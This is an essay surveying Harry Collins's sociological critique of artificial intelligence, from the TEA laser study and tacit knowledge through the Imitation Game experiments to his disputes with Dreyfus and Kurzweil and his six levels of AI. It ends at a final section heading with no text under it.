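# Harry Collins on tacit knowledge, artificial intelligence and the singularity

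## From laser building to a theory of what machines cannot learn, 1970–2010

Harry Collins (born 1943) is a British sociologist of science who has criticised artificial intelligence since the 1980s. His central claim is that human knowledge belongs to societies and not to single brains, so a machine could match human understanding only if it could learn from living in a society, as people do. He began with a master's dissertation at the University of Essex in 1970, took his doctorate at Bath, moved to Cardiff in 1997 and is now affiliated with University College London. For decades he has also studied the physicists who search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time, and he watched from the inside as they made their first detection in 2015. His case about machines grew out of his view, described in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), that science is closer to a language or a culture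 that people learn than to a set of formulae they pass on.

### The TEA laser

Around 1970, several British laboratories were trying to copy a new laser first built in Quebec, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. Journals had published good descriptions of it, but everyone who worked from these alone built something that looked like a laser and did not lase. The failure was obvious because a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke.

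Part of the trouble was the length of a wire. The circuit diagram showed a capacitor, which stores electric charge, joined to the laser's top electrode. The capacitor was big and heavy, so a builder with only the diagram naturally stood it on the bench and ran a lead up to the electrode. This lead was too long for the laser, which needed a sudden burst of current, because a long lead has a high inductance, meaning that it resists sudden changes of current. Builders who had visited a laboratory with a working laser had seen the complicated metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and they copied it.

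Collins had planned to map who had read what and who had talked to whom. He also noted whose laser worked, which turned out to be the interesting part. In an interview, *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), he calls the result lucky and very clean. Apart from the inventors, everyone with a working laser had spent time with someone else who had one, while the builders without a working laser had not. The ability to build the laser spread through socialisation, the process by which a person comes to speak, judge and act as a member of a group.

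Collins submitted his paper on the study under the title "The Sociology of the CO2 Laser". A referee, the sociologist Michael Mulkay, told him that he was writing about tacit knowledge, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but cannot fully tell. Collins had never heard of the term, but he put it in the title, published the paper in 1974 and became an authority on the subject, with mixed feelings. Polanyi was interested in an individual's personal understanding and instinct, whereas Collins thought of the knower as a group from the start. He had in mind what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called a form of life, the shared practices that give words and rules their meaning, which he had learned about from Peter Winch's book *The Idea of a Social Science*.

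The laser is good evidence that written instructions leave things out, but much weaker evidence that they must. Once somebody has said "keep the lead short", a builder or a computer can be given that information like any other. Collins needed a different kind of case to reach a conclusion about machines, and he did not sort the cases properly until 2010.

### Expert systems and the people who use them

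In the 1980s the most prominent commercial form of AI was the expert system. Its builders interviewed a specialist, wrote down the answers as "if this, then that" rules, and had a program chain the rules together to reach a diagnosis or a recommendation. This was close to a direct test of Collins's view that knowledge is held by groups. Some of the systems plainly worked, yet his view implied that an intelligent machine ought to be impossible, since, as he put it, "a machine is not a community or a member of society".

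At Bath, Collins and his colleagues used a simple software toolkit called APES to build CRYSTAL, an expert system meant to teach people how to grow specialised semiconductor crystals. *Artificial experts* (Collins, 1990) devotes much of its length to this work. Richard Ennals of Kingston Business School, who reviewed the book, took its main lesson to be that abstracting the rules of a craft is different from learning to practise it. An expert system contains only what specialists can say about their knowledge. Collins thought such a system could still be useful to people who already grow crystals, because they will supply what the rules omit. The insoluble problems come when the builders expect non-experts to use the system, which Ennals notes is awkward for companies with expert systems to sell.

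CRYSTAL was one demonstration system, so it illustrates the point more than it proves it. But as with the laser, the instructions work for people who have already spent time among practitioners.

Collins's name for what those people contribute is repair, the use of context to correct or complete what another person or a machine puts out, usually without noticing. Collins (2021), in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, begins with talk between people. Somebody mutters, the listener works out from the situation what the words must have been, and the conversation goes on. People treat machines with the same generosity. His example, from the 1990 book, is a pocket calculator. Suppose a man is 69 inches tall and wants his height in centimetres. There are 2.54 centimetres to the inch, so he keys in

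69 × 2.54 = 175.26

and gets the answer at once. But 175.26 cm is not his height, or not for longer than a moment between breaths, and it depends on the state of his hair. He reads 175.26, says "175", and comes away thinking that the calculator is better at arithmetic than he is.

An engineer's first reaction is to make the calculator round, but this helps less than it seems to, because the right precision depends on what the number is for, and 69 × 2.54 doesn't include that information. If the result is the length of a steel rod that has to fit a slot, the 0.26 matters. Collins counts knowing when and how far to approximate as part of being good at arithmetic. One can fairly object that this stretches the word, since most people would say that the calculator did the arithmetic perfectly and that choosing the precision is a separate skill. The objection doesn't affect his main point, which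 is that people judging how clever a machine is usually judge the machine together with their own repairs, and credit the machine with both.

That suggests examining any claim about machine intelligence by looking for the people who tidied up the machine's input or output. Collins had done this the year before the book appeared, in a dispute about a program that was supposed to do science.

### BACON and the cleaned data

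BACON was a series of programs by Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Zytkow and the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon. It searched tables of numbers for laws, using a handful of rules of thumb that Alai, in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism*, lists. If a quantity has the same value in every row, treat it as a constant. If two quantities rise together, look at their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, look at their product. The best-known result was Kepler's third law, which ties a planet's distance from the sun (D) to the time of its orbit (P). The first version of the program worked on three invented planets:

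| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so the program tries D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies them. The product, D³/P², is 1 in every row, which is Kepler's third law.

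In a 1989 article in *Social Studies of Science*, Peter Slezak, an Australian philosopher of cognitive science, presented discovery by computer as an "empirical refutation" of the strong programme, the Edinburgh school of sociology that looked for social causes behind all scientific beliefs, including true ones. Slezak argued that if a computer, which has no class interests, rivals or career, can find Kepler's law, the social causes were never needed.

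Collins answered in the same volume of the journal with a thought experiment. Weinman reproduces the central passage in *Computational Creativity*, a page of exercises for an AI course. Collins imagined BACON on a desert island with a wave-powered generator and asked whether it could reproduce modern science. BACON cannot do experiments, so somebody must send it data and decide whose data to send. Scientists have disagreed about the charge on oil drops, the bending of starlight by the sun and the flux of gravitational waves. If the senders supply only the numbers that fit current thinking, society has already filtered the data and largely fixed the result. If they send every version, nobody can be sure that BACON will choose as the scientists did. Collins concluded that "the data and the machine cannot solve these problems by themselves."

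Collins had run into this problem himself in 1972. He had meant to repeat the laser study on gravitational-wave detectors, but realised he could not while driving across Nevada at the end of a 7,000-mile tour of North American laboratories. A working laser burned things, but nobody could say what a working detector should do, because the physicists were still arguing about whether there was anything for it to detect. They had to agree on the answer before they could tell good data from bad. *Simulating What?* (Collins 2011) adds the case of Robert Millikan, who measured the charge on the electron and set aside readings that did not fit his view that charge comes in whole units. A rival had readings that supported the opposite view. Millikan correctly judged which selection of readings his colleagues would accept.

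The historical record supports Collins here more strongly than his thought experiment does. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, compared BACON's inputs with what Kepler and his contemporaries had. BACON's developers admitted that they had made up the three planets to fit the law exactly. A later version, BACON.3, used more realistic figures for six planets, but it needed a margin of error to find its constant. It accepted 0.971 for every planet, although the Earth's figures gave 0.986. The margin was adjustable, and deciding how much misfit to accept is the judgement Collins was talking about.

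The law of refraction is a worse case for BACON, because the program received the sines of the angles, which gives away most of the discovery. Astronomers before Kepler had Ptolemy's table for light passing from air into water, which gives refracted angles of 8, 15.5, 22.5 and 29 degrees for incoming angles of 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, and so on. Each step is exactly half a degree smaller than the one before. Heeffer found that a simple quadratic, (33n − n²)/4, where n is the incoming angle in tens of degrees, fits the whole table perfectly. A program that induced its law from the historical data would have found this formula, which is wrong. Kepler, who had a later and nearly identical table by the medieval scholar Witelo, concluded from its regular steps that Witelo had doctored the figures.

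I think Slezak's refutation fails, because BACON was never isolated from society in the way his argument needs. But Collins's reply does not establish the strong programme. A defender of Slezak can still say that Kepler's distrust of Witelo was good individual reasoning and that calling it social adds nothing. The reply also does not automatically apply to later programs, since for each new system we have to check again who prepared the data. Alai repeats a complaint by the philosopher Donald Gillies that Simon's programs only found laws that people already knew. That was true of those programs, but it is no guide to later ones.

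### Salutes and greetings

Repair explains why machines look cleverer than they are. To explain why they are useful at all, Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch argued in *The Shape of Actions* (1998) that some of the things people do are already machine-like.

They called these mimeomorphic actions, which can be reproduced by repeating the same movements. A military salute is one, because an onlooker who didn't know what it meant could still perform it acceptably by copying the arm movement. Polimorphic actions, such as greetings, require movements that change with the social context. Someone who greets a colleague with the same words and tone at nine o'clock, in the corridor ten minutes later, and at a funeral has copied the movements but got the greeting wrong. What counts as the *same* greeting depends on what people in that society would recognise as one.

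On this account, the calculator's task of multiplying 69 by 2.54 is mimeomorphic, since the steps are the same whatever the numbers describe, while telling someone your height is polimorphic. It also follows that people can move the boundary between the two kinds of action. A call centre that makes its staff read one greeting from a script turns a polimorphic action into a mimeomorphic one, which a recording can then perform equally well. Collins had already warned in 1990 against people modelling their behaviour on that of machines.

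In the same year as the book with Kusch, Collins used "socialness" to mean the capacity that polimorphic action requires, which is roughly the ability to become fluent in the ways of a society. People can exercise this ability in more than one culture, but he thought machines had none of it.

When Collins deliberately typed the non-word "jaged" in his 2011 paper to make a point about spell-checkers, his own spell-checker kept changing it to "jagged". To leave the word alone, the program would have needed some grasp of what the paragraph was about. Adding "jaged" to the dictionary would only make the program miss the error the next time he typed it by accident. Correct spelling also changes as the language does, so a program that worked as well as a human editor would have to be as firmly embedded in society as the editor is. Collins called this problem unsolved and its solution "currently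 unforeseeable". That was a fair description of the software of 2011. Large language models now readily leave deliberate misspellings alone, so the example no longer supports his general claim.

The distinction between the two kinds of action is convincing when applied to machines that replay stored movements or follow written rules, which covers nearly everything Collins was considering in 1998. It applies much less to a machine that learns from a huge number of examples how greetings vary with the occasion.

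### Three reasons why knowledge stays tacit

*Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) returned to the term that Mulkay had given Collins. Collins now divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what stops people from making it explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but have not. They may be keeping it secret, may not realise that someone else needs to be told, or may not have noticed it themselves. The short capacitor lead is an example. A machine can have any piece of this knowledge once somebody states it. Nobody could state all of it at once, but that is a practical difficulty.

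Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of the way human bodies and brains work. Balancing on a bicycle is the standard example, and Polanyi had already written down the physics. A rider who starts to tip over steers into the fall, and the tightness of the turn needed depends on the lean and the speed:

1/R = g tan θ / v²

where R is the radius of the turn, θ the angle of lean, v the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees the turn has a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed it has to be four times as tight, a little over 7 metres. No rider works this out, and knowing the formula does not help anyone to stay up, because people cannot calculate and steer fast enough. Collins's point is that this is a fact about people. If our brains were much quicker, or if bicycles fell over much more slowly, we could ride by following the formula.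 A machine with fast sensors and motors can do so already, and engineers have built robots that balance on bicycles. Somatic tacit knowledge therefore sets no limit to what machines can do, even though it supplies most of the popular examples of skills that "can't be put into words".

Riding in traffic takes more than knowing the highway code. A cyclist also has to judge whether a driver has seen her, whether a driver has left a gap to let her in or by accident, and when everyone present will excuse a broken rule. The answers differ between cities and change over the years. Collins calls this collective tacit knowledge. It belongs to the social group, and an individual acquires it only by taking part in the group's life. In his view, no method then known could give it to a machine, because nobody can write it down and nobody understands how people absorb it.

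Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers through ordinary city streets, which weakens Collins's traffic example. Perhaps less of the skill of driving is collective than he supposed, and a car can manage with fast reactions, good maps and caution. Or perhaps a machine can extract some collective tacit knowledge from recordings of how people behave, without living among them, which would damage his argument more.

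### The argument in steps

By 2010 the pieces fit together into an argument that can be set out as follows.

1. Taking part in open-ended social life, conversation included, requires polimorphic actions: people must keep adjusting what they do to the social context.
2. The knowledge behind those adjustments is collective tacit knowledge. It belongs to the group, it changes as the group changes, and nobody can write it out as a set of rules.
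3. An individual can acquire such knowledge, and keep it up to date, only through socialisation.
4. Nobody knows how to build a machine that can be socialised.
5. So nobody knows how to build a machine that matches human understanding in open-ended social life.

On this view, machines that seem to be counterexamples succeed because the task was mimeomorphic or because people are repairing the results. The conclusion is more modest than many readers think, because step 4 describes the state of engineering at a certain date, and Collins offered no proof that it would stay true. The five steps also leave open what socialisation would have to involve for something without a human body. Collins's answer relies on interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to do it. He and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans had already proposed this idea in the early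 2000s.

The third step is the most vulnerable, particularly the word "only". Stephen Turner, an American philosopher of social science, attacked the idea behind that word in his 2011 review of the book, "Starting with Tacit Knowledge, Ending with Durkheim?". The French sociologist Émile Durkheim treated society as something over and above its members, and Turner thinks that Collins's collective category revives this view without good reason. On Turner's account, which he had been developing since *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), each person builds up habits from a private history of trial and correction, rather than drawing on a common stock of hidden knowledge. Neighbours' habits end up similar enough for them to get along, and the group possesses nothing beyond these individual habits.

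Collins can reply that usage shifts without any individual deciding that it should, and that anyone who loses contact with other speakers falls behind, however good their habits were. That is a real difficulty for a view that places everything inside individuals, though Turner can answer that the person out of contact has merely stopped receiving corrections. Collins cannot easily rule out that answer, because he admits that he does not know the mechanism and that all anyone can say is that people learn by "hanging around with other humans". If Turner is right about how they learn, a machine would need only enough of the right corrections, perhaps from written records or paid human trainers, and would not have to be a member of society in any deep sense.

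## Can language replace a body? The dispute with Dreyfus and the Imitation Game, 1996–2020

Collins says that computers lack a society, whereas Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, said that they lack a body. His 1967 paper "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent" drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, philosophers who held that people understand things first by handling them and moving among them. Dreyfus argued, for example, that chairs make sense to people because human knees bend in a way that allows sitting, and that a creature with different legs would not share the concept. If he was right, socialisation alone could never make a computer intelligent.

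### Dreyfus on chess

Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, found that Dreyfus did not quite say that computers would never play good chess, although he is often remembered for it. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, he wrote that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem with explicit data and rules, which includes chess. But the same report listed chess among the "uncomputable games". No machine could follow every line of play, since there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games. A machine would have to ignore the pointless moves, as people do, and Dreyfus believed that experts could never write down how they do this. They have a feel for the board that comes from thousands of hours of play.

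IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It searched very fast, but Martin and Williams point out that it also stored 700,000 grandmaster games. When it met a position from one of them, it gave extra credit to moves that strong players had chosen and won with. Nobody had to turn the grandmasters' judgement into rules. Dreyfus may have been right about how experts think, but he was wrong about what a machine would need to benefit from their expertise. His mistake is a warning for Collins too, because a machine can gain some of people's skill from a record of what they did, without any contact with them.

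### The lion cub and Madeleine

Collins thought Dreyfus's predictions were largely right but his reasons were partly wrong. Collins (1996) made three complaints in *Embedded or embodied?*, a review of Dreyfus's book *What Computers Still Can't Do*. Dreyfus had exempted science and mathematics from the analysis he applied to the rest of culture, as if they were purely formal. He had overlooked how much users contribute to what computers seem able to do. And he had attributed to every individual what was true only of the group.

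The third complaint matters most here. Wittgenstein had remarked that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Dreyfus attributed this to the lion's own body, and Collins to the bodies of the other lions it lives among. Lions do not sit on chairs, so a language made by lions would have no word for "chair". But a lion cub able to converse could grow up among people and learn to talk about chairs as they do, "in spite of its funny legs". A language depends on the bodies of the community that makes it, but an individual with a very different body can still learn it.

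The real-life example was Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). She had been blind and severely disabled from birth and could not do simple tasks with her hands, but she spoke fluently and had learned about the world by talking with her carers. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, used her case against Dreyfus, arguing that if Madeleine could become intelligent without a normally working body, so could a computer. Collins agreed that her case refuted Dreyfus, but he still thought computers could not be intelligent, because nobody could socialise them.

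Evan Selinger, an American philosopher, thought Madeleine was a poor stand-in for a computer because, although she could do little with her body, she still had one, with a front and a back and working senses. In *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), he challenged Collins to show how an entity without any body could become fluent in any language. Collins admitted that he had shown less than he had thought, but replied that the body Selinger was defending was only "vestigial". Collins wanted to find out how the ability to become socialised declines as the body becomes more minimal. Dreyfus thought both men had a point and that Collins still underrated bodily engagement.

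Selinger's objection is a good one, because Madeleine's case suggests that a person can learn a language with very little bodily skill but cannot show that something with no body could. The evidence is also weak. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, conceded that Sacks is not a reliable source on this point because he was writing for a different purpose. *Derived embodiment and imaginative capacities in interactional expertise* (2013) argues from neuroscience and psychology that competent language use relies on the body in a "derived" form. On that view, someone who learned about surgery only by talking would still be using words such as "cut" and "press" that she had first understood through her own hands, whereas a computer has no such experience to draw on.

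Selinger (2008), in *Collins's incorrect depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence*, also argued that Dreyfus had criticised only programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, not every possible form of AI, so his argument could not settle what later designs would need. Collins (2008), in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, admitted that he had always taken Dreyfus to mean computers in general, an understandable reading given the title of the 1967 paper. He added that if Selinger was right, he and Dreyfus disagreed less than he had thought. Collins's own claim covered every design. He held that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, until someone found a way to embed it in social life.

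### Talking about a practice without practising it

Interactional expertise is the expertise people can learn through talk alone, by long conversation with a field's practitioners. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the field's work and add to it. Practitioners normally have both.

The term came from Collins's fieldwork among gravitational-wave physicists in the late 1990s, when he noticed that he could join in their technical arguments. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype was already quiet enough, and that LIGO's four-kilometre arms would supply the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of building up the light in the detector that LIGO would need. It had not, so Collins asked whether the new arrangement could add noise.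 "Of course," said Barish, but he said it would be technical noise, which hard work could remove, and not fundamental noise. Collins had found a gap in the argument, though he could not have done the calculations or built any part of the detector.

Collins and Evans turned this into a bold conjecture, the strong interactional hypothesis. It holds that a person with enough interactional expertise could do as well as a practitioner in any test that uses only language. They do not claim that talk can teach anyone to ride a bicycle or operate on a patient.

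Dreyfus rejected even the weaker claim about understanding. Someone might master the way surgeons talk, he wrote, but would not understand surgery without being able to tell thousands of different cuts apart. He was also willing to say that nobody could be a good sports coach without having played at the highest level. Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, replied that modern work would be impossible if this were true. Each specialist on a large detector can do only one or two of the jobs and must coordinate with the colleagues who do the others. Gary Sanders, for example, managed LIGO and then the building of a 30-metre telescope.

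This is a convincing answer to Dreyfus's extreme position, but less so to a moderate one. Sanders was a physicist by training and a specialist has at least practised something related, so neither had to learn everything from talk.

Collins also conceded that although an individual can learn the language of tennis through talk alone, a society whose members only talked could never have created it. Collins and Evans suspect that the language would also wither or become distorted if its speakers lost touch with the players. Interactional expertise is in this sense parasitic on the practice of others.

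### How the Imitation Game works

To test these ideas, Collins and Evans returned to the parlour game that gave Alan Turing the idea for his test, in which men and women pretend to be each other. Their Imitation Game uses no machines except to carry the messages. With blind and sighted people, it works like this:

1. A sighted judge sends written questions to two hidden people. One is sighted and answers as herself, and the other is blind and pretends to be sighted.
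2. The judge compares the answers and tries to say which person is the pretender.
3. The experimenters then reverse the roles, so that a blind judge questions a blind person and a sighted pretender.
4. They repeat both versions with other people and compare how often the judges succeed.

Blind people spend their lives hearing sighted people talk, while few sighted people spend much time among the blind. If understanding comes from immersion in talk, blind people should be much better at pretending to be sighted than sighted people are at pretending to be blind.

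The first experiments, which began in 2004, dealt with colour-blindness and perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note by ear. In the colour game, judges with normal colour vision questioned a person with normal vision and a colour-blind person pretending to have it. Collins and Evans, quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), reported that the two were indistinguishable, and explained this by the pretenders' lifelong immersion in the language of colour. Judges with perfect pitch, by contrast, could pick out the pretenders. Perfect pitch is rare, so people without it have seldom talked at length with those who have it. Colour-blindness is an easy case for the theory, however, because most colour-blind people see many colours and confuse only some.

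Blindness is a much harder case. Collins and Evans say they did not really believe their own hypothesis and began testing blind people to find where it failed. They recruited people who had lost their sight very early in life, and told the judges to ask about things a small child would not have seen. One question was how far over the line a tennis ball must land for the umpire to see clearly that it is out. Sighted judges found it very hard to identify the blind people who pretended to be sighted, while sighted people who pretended to be blind did far worse. Collins says this indicates, but does not prove, that physical experience is not crucial to passing.

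A European Research Council grant of €2.26 million then paid for a larger programme from 2011 to 2016. Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016) lists partner universities from Palermo to Uppsala and gives the aim as comparing societies across cultures and over time. In the improved version of the game, judges of both sexes identified pretenders of the opposite sex more often than chance would explain, although Collins had got no clear result from similar games in the late 1980s.

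That result is a little awkward for the theory, because men and women also spend their lives talking to each other. Collins and Evans can say that this immersion is shallower than a blind person's in the sighted world, but without a separate measure of depth, they could explain away any failure the same way. They acknowledge that a fair test needs people who had every chance to learn from talk and no chance to learn in any other way, and that such people are rare.

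### Collins answers as a physicist

Collins also played the game himself. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions by email, and Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered them. Nine more physicists from the field then read both sets of answers, knowing that Collins had written one set. Collins (2016) reports in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* that seven could not tell which was which and two chose him as the real physicist. Some accounts misreport the vote. *Scientific Expert or Not. Does it matter?*, for example, says that seven of the nine chose Collins.

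None of the nine identified him correctly, which is impressive, but the conditions helped him. The rules banned mathematical and personal questions, and the organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* noted that one mathematical problem would surely have given him away. Collins had also read and written a great deal about the field, so his success does not show what conversation alone can teach.

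He repeated the exercise in 2015, after several years of less contact with the field. This time he was tested on eight questions, and each answer earned one to four marks, for a maximum of 32. The markers received all 72 answers in random order. The table gives the average totals.

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists | Marked by Collins |
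|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Three other physicists and astronomers | 19 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists placed Collins close to their own colleagues and well above the other physicists, who worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave group. The social scientists in the middle column could hardly tell anyone apart, so the result of such a test depends heavily on who is judging.

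Collins's worst mistake was about why one might build a detector underground. He thought the main reason was to escape changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air, and he marked the physicists down for disagreeing. He would have been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more, and he had missed the change. One wrong answer is weak evidence, but it fits his view that this kind of knowledge goes out of date unless a person keeps talking to the community.

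### Imogen, pets and computers

Imogen, who appears in the title of Collins's 2020 paper, is an idealised version of Rachel Dolezal, a white woman who pretended to be black and led a local branch of the NAACP, an American civil-rights organisation. Imogen is honest about being white, but she identifies as black, immerses herself in black culture until she is fluent in it, and represents black people politically. Collins argues that she commits no "epistemological misdemeanour", because being born white does not prevent her from knowing what she needs to know. He does not say that Dolezal knew enough, or that such representation is politically wise.

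A reader of Collins's draft objected that Imogen would have to suffer racism to understand it, and would otherwise have only a set of propositions about it. Collins answered that fluency is richer than a list of facts, but he doubts that it could give anyone the experience of torture or childbirth.

In the paper, Collins also withdraws part of what he had said about Madeleine. Cats and dogs grow up surrounded by human conversation, yet none has learned to talk. A learner therefore needs the right kind of brain as well as people to talk to, and so far such brains have developed only in the bodies of a species that evolved to speak. Madeleine had inherited such a brain and computers have not, so Collins now called his earlier support for Lenat "over-hasty". He thought Dreyfus would have had a stronger case if he had defended the need for this "species body" instead of insisting on each individual's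 experience.

Collins saw it as an open question, which AI research was trying to answer, whether engineers can build an equivalent brain without a body. If they can, he wrote, the machine could learn any human culture by immersion in its talk and pass the most demanding Turing test, without needing to sit on chairs or play tennis. He thought deep learning, which trains layered networks on large amounts of data, was promising but "not there yet".

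So lacking a body does not rule out a machine that has only language, and Collins's case against machines rests on whether they can be socialised, which for him took conversation as well as reading. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a physicist whose early claims to have detected gravitational waves had lost all credibility, published a paper linking them to gamma-ray bursts. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it. To an outsider it looked like a possible Nobel-winning discovery, and in 2015 the software that screens submissions to the physicists' main online archive still passed it. Physicists knew to ignore the paper from what they had told one another about Weber. A machine that learned only from the journals would miss those conversations, though it might notice that hardly anyone cited him.

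## "Artifictional Intelligence" and the rejection of the singularity, 2018–2021

Deep learning weakened one of Collins's oldest objections, that programmers cannot write down everything people know. A deep-learning network makes a guess, receives feedback on how good it was, and adjusts the connections between its artificial neurons to make better guesses more likely, so nobody has to supply the rules. By 2018 such networks had greatly improved machine translation, and AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, had taught itself to play chess and Go better than any human.

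In *Artifictional Intelligence*, Collins (2018) accepted these successes but denied that they amounted to human-like intelligence. The website Conversational Leadership quotes the book's two main claims. The first is that no computer will be fluent in a natural language, or pass a severe Turing test, unless it is fully embedded in normal human society. The second is that incremental progress with current techniques will never achieve this embedding. The first claim restates Collins's 2010 argument, and the second is a forecast that can be tested against later machines.

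### Two drawings of a brain

Collins's main opponent in the book is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who works at Google. Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029 and predicted the singularity for 2045. The singularity is the point at which machines would design ever cleverer machines and surpass human intelligence. Kurzweil describes the brain as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers. The lowest ones respond to simple features such as the strokes of a letter, and higher ones to letters, words and objects. Signals also travel downwards, so a reader who has seen A, P, P and L expects an E.

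One drawing in the book shows a man called Sam with a brain of this kind. Collins told Justin Richards, who interviewed him for the computing society BCS, that people who knew about brains thought the picture naive, but he would accept it for the sake of argument. A second drawing adds a top layer made up of the pattern recognisers in the brains of everyone Sam associates with. Sam may see a long, flat piece of wood, but he can recognise it as a cricket bat only because other people have given him the idea of one. In a society without cricket, the top layer would contain nothing to match the shape.

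Kurzweil argued that if recognising patterns is not real understanding, then people have no real understanding either. According to the Norwegian newspaper Ny Tid, Collins answered that recognising things is only a small part of knowledge. People also learn many ways of organising the world, which vary between cultures and keep changing.

The second drawing explains well where Sam's concepts come from, but it doesn't show that a machine must lack the top layer. Other people's neurons affect Sam only through what those people say, write and do, and a network trained on the internet receives a huge sample of that. Collins partly granted this in 2021. He called it a triumph for deep learning that networks were picking up racism and sexism from online text, because this showed "a capacity for socialisation".

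### Six levels of AI

The book also sorts the possible aims of AI into six levels, which Collins restated in his 2021 article.

| Level | Collins's name | What it means | Turing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Engineered intelligence | Devices that control washing machines or power stations | Nobody thinks to ask |
| II | Asymmetrical prostheses | Machines that do a job people once did, such as Siri | Might pass an easy one |
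| III | Symmetrical culture-consumers | Machines that absorb human culture and handle context as well as people do | Would pass a demanding one |
| IV | Humanity-challenging culture-consumers | The same, by broadly the same mechanism as people | Would pass a demanding one |
| V | Autonomous human-like society | Groups of machines that develop human-like cultures of their own | Would pass a demanding one |
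| VI | Autonomous alien society | Groups of machines with a non-human kind of intelligence | Nobody would know what to ask |

Collins didn't mind that the boundary between the first two levels is vague, since it depends mostly on whether people feel they are dealing with something like a human mind. He cared about the step from Level II to Level III. People repair a Level II machine's output without noticing, but the machine cannot do the same with what they say. A Level III machine could make sense of a muttered or half-finished remark as easily as people make sense of its output. It would not need to be conscious or to work like a brain, and it might not need a human-like body. Collins thought Level V machines would need such bodies, because a group could not create and sustain a human-like culture without them.

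In 2021 Collins placed the best machines at the top of Level II, with a huge jump still needed to reach the next level. AlphaZero could beat anyone at Go, but he argued that a human opponent in April 2020 would have asked how you were coping with the pandemic before making a move. This is an odd thing to expect of a Go program, though it shows what he thought machines lacked. Chatbots now make such small talk easily, so the example no longer distinguishes people from machines.

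### The trophy and the suitcase

Collins's criterion for Level III was a demanding Turing test. Baum (2020), reviewing the book in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, describes the test as a long text conversation in which highly skilled judges may ask about almost anything. Its forerunner was a test based on editing text. Collins (1997), in *The editing test for the deep problem of AI*, had argued that all the problems of AI are versions of a single problem, which is how to make a computer that learns from its surroundings, including social ones, as people do.

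The book adds quick checks that readers can try on their own phones. The best known uses this sentence:

*The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too small.*

A French translator has to decide what "it" refers to, because "trophy" is masculine (*le trophée*) and "suitcase" is feminine (*la valise*). Here "it" refers to the suitcase, so the pronoun should be *elle*. If "small" is changed to "big", "it" refers to the trophy and the pronoun should be *il*. The translator can't tell this from the grammar of the English sentence and has to know that trophies go into suitcases. Google Translate chose the masculine both times.

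Pairs of this kind are called Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Researchers held a contest based on them in New York. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) recalls that AI companies either stayed away or entered machines that performed abjectly. He had told Richards that AI "won't even get to level 3 by the current means". He thought progress would take a breakthrough, and that this was unlikely until researchers tried to make social machines instead of brains.

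In September 2020 Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who had helped devise the challenge, told Collins that machines now solved about 90% of the schemas. Collins answered that this made no difference to his argument. Machines still failed many similar problems, people scored nearly 100%, and the improvement looked to him like a set of "Band-aids".

He had a point about the score. A schema has two possible answers, so a machine that truly solves 80% and guesses the rest will get 90% right. But he also called the gap between 90% and 100% a difference in quality, not quantity, and that claim has not held up well. Current language models translate both trophy sentences correctly and also cope with newly invented sentences of the same type. The new sentences matter more because, as Collins pointed out, every online discussion of an example helps machines to learn it, so success with the trophy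 sentences alone would prove little.

Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus also criticised deep learning, but they wanted a different remedy. In *Rebooting AI* (2019) they proposed building much knowledge into machines by hand, including common sense, basic physics and some ethical principles, and having the machines learn from there. Collins agreed that a learner needs some foundation, such as the ability to recognise simple shapes, but he wanted it to be shallow because a child can learn any culture, whereas a machine filled with Western science and manners would apply one society's view of the world everywhere. He also found it odd that they wanted to replace the Turing test when Davis's own questions were such a good version of it.

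Later systems support Collins's side of this dispute. Large language models, which are trained to predict text and then trained further, learned many languages and customs with very little hand-written knowledge. But they count against his forecast about then-current methods, because they are deep-learning systems whose basic design dates from 2017, the year before his book.

### What happened when machines took the test

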